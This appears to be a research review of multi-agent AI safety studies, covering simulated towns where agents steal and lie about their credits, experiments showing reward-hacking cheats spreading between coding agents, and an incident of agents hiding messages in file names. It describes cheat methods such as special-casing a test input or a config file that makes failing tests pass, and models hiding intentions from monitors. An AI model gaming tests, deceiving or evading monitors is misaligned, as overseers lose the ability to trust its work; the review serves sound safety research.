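Simulated towns give agents fewer partners and more reasons to deal with each other. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), a study from the company Emergence AI, places ten agents in a town with more than 40 locations for 15 days. The agents have lasting memories and can use more than 120 tools to talk, publish, trade, vote, steal, punch each other or burn down buildings. An agent dies if its energy runs out, and recharging costs credits. Agents can pass laws with 70% of the vote.

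The researchers ran four towns with a single model each and one with a mixture of all four. The rules against theft, violence, arson and deception were the same everywhere. The crime totals come from Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the company's own account of the runs:

| Model | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 32 |
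| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | 15 |

The Grok town collapsed within four days. The GPT-5-mini agents were peaceful but did too little to survive, and all died within a week. Yetman (2026), in *Researchers Left AI Agents In A Simulation Without Supervision*, brought these results back into the news in November 2026 and described agents as breaking rules to achieve their goals, much as humans do.

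That description leaves out how strongly the prompts encouraged conflict. Agents had to keep up a score called Influence, and the prompt listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to raise it, while also describing violence as criminal. One agent's role was to "manufacture productive conflict", and another's was to gather intelligence and "take what you can". The models responded very differently to these mixed instructions, but the agents didn't come up with crime on their own.

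The Claude town may also have been peaceful without a norm against violence, because its ten agents were copies of a model that would refuse to punch anyone. Similarly, 98% of the town's 332 votes were in favour, but the agents may have been following a majority or may each have agreed with the proposals. Akkil and colleagues counted the laws that agents passed but did not measure whether the agents obeyed them.

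The agents in this town were also not especially honest. Credit records confirmed 18 cases in which a Claude agent said it had run out of credits, and often begged for more, while it still had some. There were seven such cases in the mixed town, four in the Grok town and three in the Gemini town.

### What changed in mixed company

The mixed town is more informative about influence, because researchers can compare each model's behaviour there with its behaviour among its own copies:

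| Model | Violations per 100 actions among copies | Violations per 100 actions in the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Claude | 0.0 | 0.04 |

Akkil and colleagues call these changes "normative drift" and suggest that the better-behaved majority restrained the Grok agents. The drop for Grok is large, but the agents' roles also changed. Grok played all ten roles in the all-Grok town but only three in the mixed town, where Gemini had the role that called for manufacturing conflict. A fair comparison would look at Grok in the same three roles in both towns. Grok agents would also have less to retaliate against if other agents attacked less, which would be a form of influence but not a shared norm.

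The change in the Claude agents attracted particular attention, but the evidence for it is three violations in 8,168 actions, all by one agent whose role was to take risks that others avoided. Two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 violations in the paper's breakdown of the mixed town, though the company reports a higher total of 352. Because so few agents were responsible, the total is weak evidence about the customs of the town as a whole.

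Crime in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have developed some internal restraint. A simpler possible explanation is that seven of the ten agents had died by then, according to the company's account.

### How repeatable are these societies?

Akkil and colleagues ran each set-up several times and report that the overall outcome was consistent, but their figures come from one representative run per town. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) rebuilt the town from the published prompts and logs and ran it 79 times with Grok agents. Results varied widely between runs with identical rules, so precise crime totals from a single run don't mean much.

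They also added sanctions, because the original town had no automatic punishment for reported crimes. Sanctions didn't change the behaviour of the agents that received them. In one set of runs, a single agent committed at least 86% of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions, and the median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. Offenders also targeted the agents that had reported them. The offenders evidently had no stake, in Anagnou and Salge's sense, in avoiding punishment. All three researchers helped design the software that blocks crimes in advance, so they had an interest in showing that punishment is inadequate, but they registered their plans beforehand and published every run.

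Emergence AI has since run a second experiment with seven towns over 16 days. 华尔街见闻's *研究显示AI智能体在模拟实验中撒谎、偷窃，投票“杀死”同类*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report, describes agents that gave in to social pressure after the researchers introduced events such as phishing attacks. In one scenario, agents accepted false information from others without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent, which resembles the laboratory results on wrong majorities. Researchers could separate social pressure from shared gullibility by giving each agent the same false information privately and having it vote alone.

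The original towns may also contain useful data on moods. The prompt told agents to end every turn by describing their emotional state in two or three words, such as "quietly content". These descriptions aren't among the 11 indicators that Akkil and colleagues report. Researchers could check whether an agent's description changes after it meets an unhappy neighbour, and whether the change lasts and affects its votes or its willingness to share credits. They would first have to delete the agent's record of the meeting.

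## How cheating spreads between agents, and what group behaviour means for safety

The best-documented harmful behaviour to spread between agents is cheating on programming tasks. In reward hacking, an agent earns a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of solving the problem. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents to test whether agents pick this up from each other. Five of the six main models came from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, and most agents ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

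### One accepted cheat

Each agent gets a programming problem and tests it can run. One test expects a wrong answer, so correct code always fails it. The instructions forbid code that singles out particular test inputs, and tell the agent to stop and explain if it can't complete the task. An honest agent can report the faulty test or hand in correct code that fails it. A cheating agent typically writes code that returns the wrong answer only for that test's input.

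Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared file of their teammates' latest code, marked "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it didn't. A third of the agents cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty, so they evidently weren't copying teammates. The cause was one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to lone agents, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who didn't get it.

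Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This comparison probably overstates the influence of teammates. Some problems tempt agents to cheat more than others, and teammates seem to have worked on the same problem, so a team with one cheat was likely to produce more anyway. Vaid's experiments with planted files avoid this difficulty and still show a very large effect. With GPT-5.6 Luna, 44% of agents cheated when the file held no cheat and 96% did once Vaid added an accepted one. The same change raised cheating among GPT-4.1 agents from 9% to 86%, and among GPT-5.6 Terra agents from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

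Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw its six neighbours' latest code without any labels. Every network had one planted cheater, 64 planted honest agents and 191 ordinary ones. Ordinary agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On one problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds.

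Most of the first cheats must have had a cause other than copying, because the planted cheater had only six neighbours and about 21 agents (11% of 191) made those first cheats. A follow-up experiment suggests that seeing teammates fail may have been one cause. When agents saw six honest teammates fail the test, 14% cheated, whereas none did with an empty file. The task also mattered a great deal, since all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem.

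### Why rejecting the cheat helped little

Most agents copied a cheat even when the file marked it as rejected. Copying fell only from 96% to 68% when the file included a one-line note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheater had been penalised.

A likely reason is that agents can still see the code after it is rejected. Every correct solution fails the faulty test, so an agent that has been trying honestly is stuck, and the rejected cheat shows it how to pass. The agent can run the tests itself and see that the method works. The "rejected" label may not distinguish the cheat from honest work, since the program also marks correct code as rejected.

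Vaid also had an AI reviewer read each submission. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat also cheated. A third of team agents cheated even with an empty file, so some of those 59 might have cheated anyway, and the reviewer may have prevented more copying than it appears to have.

Warnings worked better, provided they came early. When the file had no labels, a chat message from an honest agent that named the faulty test and the rule cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. In another experiment, two warnings cut it from 61 of 80 to 2. But once the file marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning. A similar note placed in the file instead of the chat had almost no effect.

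### Is it a norm?

Vaid argues that the automatic check supplied a group norm, because agents cheated most when they saw that a cheat had been accepted. Agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning to justify cheating. Vaid also considers a simpler explanation, that the shared file teaches agents a method they can use.

Both explanations seem to be partly right. The sentence about acceptance contains no method, but it made lone agents much more likely to cheat. But removing the labels from the file only reduced copying from 81 of 84 agents to 74, and an unlabelled snippet of cheating code raised cheating among lone agents from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60.

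Neither explanation requires a social norm in Bicchieri's sense, in which agents follow a rule partly because they think others expect them to. The approval came from a program, and teammates didn't object if an agent stayed honest. When Vaid presented the accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with 84 of 84 when it appeared to be a teammate's. The teammate's example increased copying, but most agents copied the cheat without it. The honest agents' warnings look more like norm enforcement than the cheating does, although they also gave teammates useful information about the test.

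The cheating habit largely disappeared without the original conversation. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a new problem with an empty file, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

### Passing a cheat between different models

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that developers can contain cheating by mixing models. The researchers trained small open-weight models by reinforcement learning until the models cheated, then showed the cheating models' code to other models working on different tasks. One cheat added a configuration file that made failing tests show up as passing.

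After seeing ten examples, Claude Opus 4.7 used such a cheat in 85% of its submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77%, Claude Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in fewer than 1%. But when the researchers sent back the test failures and let GPT-5.5 revise, it cheated on about a quarter of the problems it had first failed. How models rank in one set-up is a poor guide to how they rank in another. An OpenAI model resisted best in the first version of this experiment, but in Vaid's experiment OpenAI models readily cheated and the Anthropic model never did.

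Hu and colleagues also worked out when a rare cheat should spread. Suppose each agent sees k passing submissions from the previous agent, and a small fraction x of them are cheats. The chance that one of the k is a cheat is about kx. If an agent that sees one cheat copies it with probability θ, and an agent that sees none solves the task honestly with probability u, the next fraction of cheats among passing submissions is about kθx/u. The cheat spreads if:

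kθ/u > 1

With five examples and a 6% chance of copying, the ratio is 0.5 when agents can solve 60% of tasks, so the cheat dies out. If they can solve only 20%, the ratio is 1.5 and the cheat spreads. The same agents could therefore be safe on easy work but spread cheating on hard work, where there are too few honest solutions to crowd out the cheats. In some chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents working on hard tasks, cheating increased after the original cheater had left, and the comments justifying it became more persuasive.

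### Fifteen ways for a group to fail

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, which included the sellers that agreed to fix prices, looks at a much wider range of failures. The researchers built small simulations of 15 risks, from hoarding computer time to losing information as agents pass it along. These are some of the results:

| Setting | Failure | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Three sellers that can message each other | Prices rise or stay high | 1, 0 and 3 of 5 runs with three different prompts |
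| One drone relays map values to another | It reports false values | All 8 runs, and 72 of 128 reports |
| Seven agents favour a popular false story, three check it | The summarising agent accepts the story | 6 of 10 runs |
| A senior doctor gives bad advice to a medical team | The final plan follows it | 10 of 10 runs if the prompt stresses the doctor's experience, otherwise 0 of 10 |
| Agents pass along an ambiguous travel or trading request | None asks what the user meant | Every run |
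| Two agents try to sneak a number past a regulator | The number gets through | 0 of 10 runs |

The frequencies are hard to interpret because most conditions had three to ten runs, some used old models such as GPT-4o mini, and the researchers designed each scenario to invite a particular failure. The medical result also mainly reflects the prompt, since describing a doctor as highly experienced could change the decision of a single agent that read the same advice.

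The results for ambiguous requests are better evidence that group work changes behaviour. GPT-4o always asked for clarification when it received such a request directly, but agents running it never asked when they had a role in a chain. But the role instructions may have mattered more than the other agents. Testing a lone agent told to play the travel planner would help settle this.

The researchers conclude that safeguards on individual agents can't prevent these failures alone, but their experiments support only the narrower claim that adding instructions often isn't enough. For example, five agents sharing a server still asked for too much computing power when told to put the system's needs first, although they did less damage than agents told to put themselves first.

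### What a test of one agent misses

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., Cooperative AI Foundation, 2025) recommends testing how AI systems behave together, since developers mostly test them alone. Vaid's results strongly support this. A developer who tested GPT-5.6 Luna by itself would have seen it cheat 7% of the time and missed how easily that rate rises above 90%.

Testing one group may not be enough either, because populations of different sizes can settle on opposite choices. De Marzo and colleagues also found that each agent's own bias tended to weaken in larger groups, while the majority's influence did not. A group of 500 might therefore get stuck on a position its members disfavour, even if a group of 50 does not.

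One objection is that these tests don't always need a group. In many of Vaid's experiments, one live agent reading a file Vaid had prepared was enough to reveal the problem. Developers could add such files to their existing tests with little extra work. Flint and colleagues similarly predicted the choices of huge populations from one agent's responses to every possible memory.

This works only if the developer knows what the agent will encounter. It wouldn't reveal a cheat that agents invent together, or a harm that no individual agent commits. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes a hacking group that split a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks for separate Claude agents. Each agent could follow its safety rules while the system did harm. Anderson also found very few multi-agent tests in the safety reports that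 developers publish with their models.

*Agentic Microphysics* (2026) adds that researchers can't tell from a list of risks, such as the 2025 report's list of miscoordination, conflict and collusion, which rules of interaction are enough to cause them. To find out, they have to vary the rules and watch what the population does.

### Can a few agents redirect the rest?

In the naming game, a committed minority as small as 2% could replace an established convention. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested in *Mind Viruses* whether one agent could also spread an ideology. They put the agent in a team of six working on a coding project and gave it a prompt that an automatic search had optimised for persuasion. The ideologies ranged from a love of whales to the supremacy of AI over people.

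Some teams abandoned their work. One group of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents began planning software to translate whale calls. Agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model took up AI supremacy, but those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 didn't.

Overall, the study is fairly reassuring. Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, and a brief warning in its prompt made an agent almost immune. The ideas also changed as agents retold them. In a longer chain of agents, a message about American dominance ended up as a note about the Linux systems the agents ran on. The researchers call the risk real but currently limited.

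Warnings worked much better here than against an accepted cheat, probably because a strange ideology distracts an agent from its task, while a cheat helps the agent finish it. An agent can recognise a manifesto as irrelevant, but working code from a teammate is exactly what it needs. If this explanation is right, shortcuts are more dangerous than propaganda, and an attacker would do better to offer agents something useful.

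### Copies that fail together

Many agents run the same model, so whatever makes one misbehave may make many misbehave at once. Anderson describes an attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during tests of the agents' hacking skills. The agents exchanged hidden messages through file names inside a compromised system, shared ways to break in, and called themselves a swarm. One reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing the same.

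Anderson infers that agents can misbehave together even without sharing a long-term goal. An agent might behave well in most situations and badly in one. If thousands of copies meet that one situation, they may all misbehave. A common codebase or website could trigger this even if the agents never communicate.

The Hugging Face case doesn't show how strongly the agents influenced each other. As Anderson points out, an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI had also turned off monitoring and weakened the models' refusals for the tests. The message board may mainly have helped agents do what they were already trying to do.

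Anderson recommends monitoring agents with a different model, preferably from another family. Hu and colleagues found that separate AI reviewers blocked most cheats but also rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers let more cheats through when they could see that the code had passed the tests. The acceptance that encouraged Vaid's agents to cheat may therefore also mislead monitors, including those made by a different company.

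### Emotion vectors as an alarm

If affect-like states influence what agents do, developers could monitor those states for early signs of cheating. The "desperate" vector that made Claude cheat more often also became more active in one ordinary run as the model's attempts failed. Rising activity in this vector across many agents might be a sign that a group is close to cheating, before any of its code looks suspicious.

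Vaid's finding that agents cheated more after seeing honest teammates fail would fit this idea, but the agents may instead have calmly inferred that the test can't be passed honestly. Vaid didn't measure emotion vectors, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

Vaid measured a related effect in a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, using a probe that detects whether the model represents cheating as permitted. Scores were scaled so that an agent working alone gets 0 and an agent told that cheating is allowed gets 1. Agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49, and those that saw the same cheat without labels scored 0.35. The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference between the two groups is uncertain, but both scored well above lone agents. A group can therefore affect what an agent represents internally, although the effect measured here concerned permission, not emotion.

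The main weakness of an alarm based on emotion is that an agent could cheat while calm if it believes cheating is allowed, since it would have no reason to be desperate. A practical alarm would need to track several states, and only someone with access to the model's activations could use it.

Training models to avoid triggering a monitor creates a further risk. Vaid cites work by Bowen Baker and colleagues in which a monitor could spot cheating in a model's written reasoning. When they added the monitor to the training reward, heavily trained models kept cheating but hid their intentions. Emotion vectors might become unreliable in the same way if used in training, so using them only for monitoring seems safer.

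### Norms as a safety resource

Agents that are sensitive to a group's rules could also be safer. A community relies on many unwritten expectations, more than a developer could list in a prompt. An agent that could learn them would be easier for people to predict and work with. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) warns that agents taking over human roles might otherwise break the norms and institutions that people maintain.

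Gillian Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell propose a research agenda on this ability, which they call normative competence, and on the institutions that would support it. *Reading the Room* (2026) addresses the same subject in language models. It also cites a 2018 paper in which Hadfield-Menell, McKane Andrus and Hadfield argue that "silly rules", which have no direct effect on anyone's welfare, make it easier to see whether a community enforces its norms. In a related result, the pointless berry taboo helped reinforcement learners practise punishment.

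Joel Leibo and colleagues, who credit Hadfield with much of their thinking, develop the idea in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024). They argue that appropriate behaviour depends on the situation, so a joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant may be wrong for a customer-service agent. On this view, a single list of approved behaviours isn't enough, because an agent also has to work out what its setting calls for.

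Current models can evidently follow a norm once they know it, and their main difficulty is learning it from other agents. *NormGym* (2026) placed agents among others that already followed a norm the newcomers didn't know, and measured how often the newcomers both completed their task and followed the norm. Claude Opus 5 did both 55% of the time, although it completed 96% of the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol did both 44% of the time, but 91% when the researchers told it the norm. The best human participant reached 88%.

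Greater normative competence can be dangerous if the group has bad norms, because an agent that learns from what its team accepts will learn to cheat if the team accepts cheating. Vaid's agents had an explicit rule against cheating but gave more weight to the evidence that cheats were getting through. The hopeful case therefore depends on agents being able to tell whose approval counts and on graders approving the right things. Claude Opus 5.5's refusals show that an agent can follow a stated rule under this kind of pressure, but they don't show that it would also adapt well to the unstated rules of a new workplace.

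### Which measures have been tested?

Researchers have tried several ways of preventing group failures, though mostly in simulations:

| Measure | Result so far |
|---|---|
| Early warnings from honest agents | Large drop in cheating, but most agents still cheat once a cheat is accepted (Vaid) |
| Standing warning in each prompt | Near-total immunity to designed ideologies (Papadopoulos and colleagues) |
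| Agents reviewing their own code | Fewer cheats from every model tested, but most still produce some (Hu and colleagues) |
| Fee for moving another agent up a queue | Fewer cases of two agents shutting out a third (*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*) |
| Mediator in a dispute over norms | Agreement in all 3 runs, compared with brief agreement in 1 of 3 without (*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*) |
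| Hidden tests before work is accepted | Proposed by Vaid, not yet tested |
| Deleting rejected cheats from shared files | Proposed by Vaid, not yet tested |

The two untested proposals look especially promising because they address the causes Vaid identified. Hidden tests would stop the system from approving most cheats, and deleting rejected cheats would keep other agents from seeing the method. But people investigating a failure need to know what the agents did, so a developer could keep a full record for human overseers and show agents a cleaned version. The overseers would have to read the agents' logs together, because a harmful project divided into innocent parts can't be recognised from any one log.

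Limiting contact between agents has had mixed results. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that ideologies spread much less when the infected agent could reach the team only through one other agent. In Vaid's experiment, cheating reached 34% of agents in randomly linked networks and 26% in clustered ones, but the experiment was too small to establish a difference. Cutting links would also block warnings and can leave a population split between several conventions. It therefore makes more sense as a way to isolate misbehaving agents than as a permanent restriction.

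Mixing models seems useful for monitoring, but unreliable for stopping problems from spreading. Cheats passed easily between model families, and in the forecasting markets, steady models joined the bubbles around them.

Rules that change what agents gain may hold up better than instructions. In the queue experiment, three agents needed the same processor, and an agent that had just finished a job could move another agent to the front. When this was free, the first and third agents tended to help each other until the cheap hours ran out, leaving the second unable to finish. An $80 fee made their alliance short-lived. But the experiment had only six trials, and a fee that works in one queue could be wrong for another.

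Such rules also need someone with the authority to impose them. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' report *Risks and controls for multi agent systems* (2026) has a separate chapter on agents controlled by a single organisation. That organisation can inspect every message, change the grading and shut the system down. When agents from different companies meet in a market, no company can do this for all of them. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) points out that existing institutions assume people can oversee events at human speed. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, based on a 2026 workshop with the Brookings Institution, concludes that current governance frameworks aren't equipped for the risks of interaction between different actors' systems.
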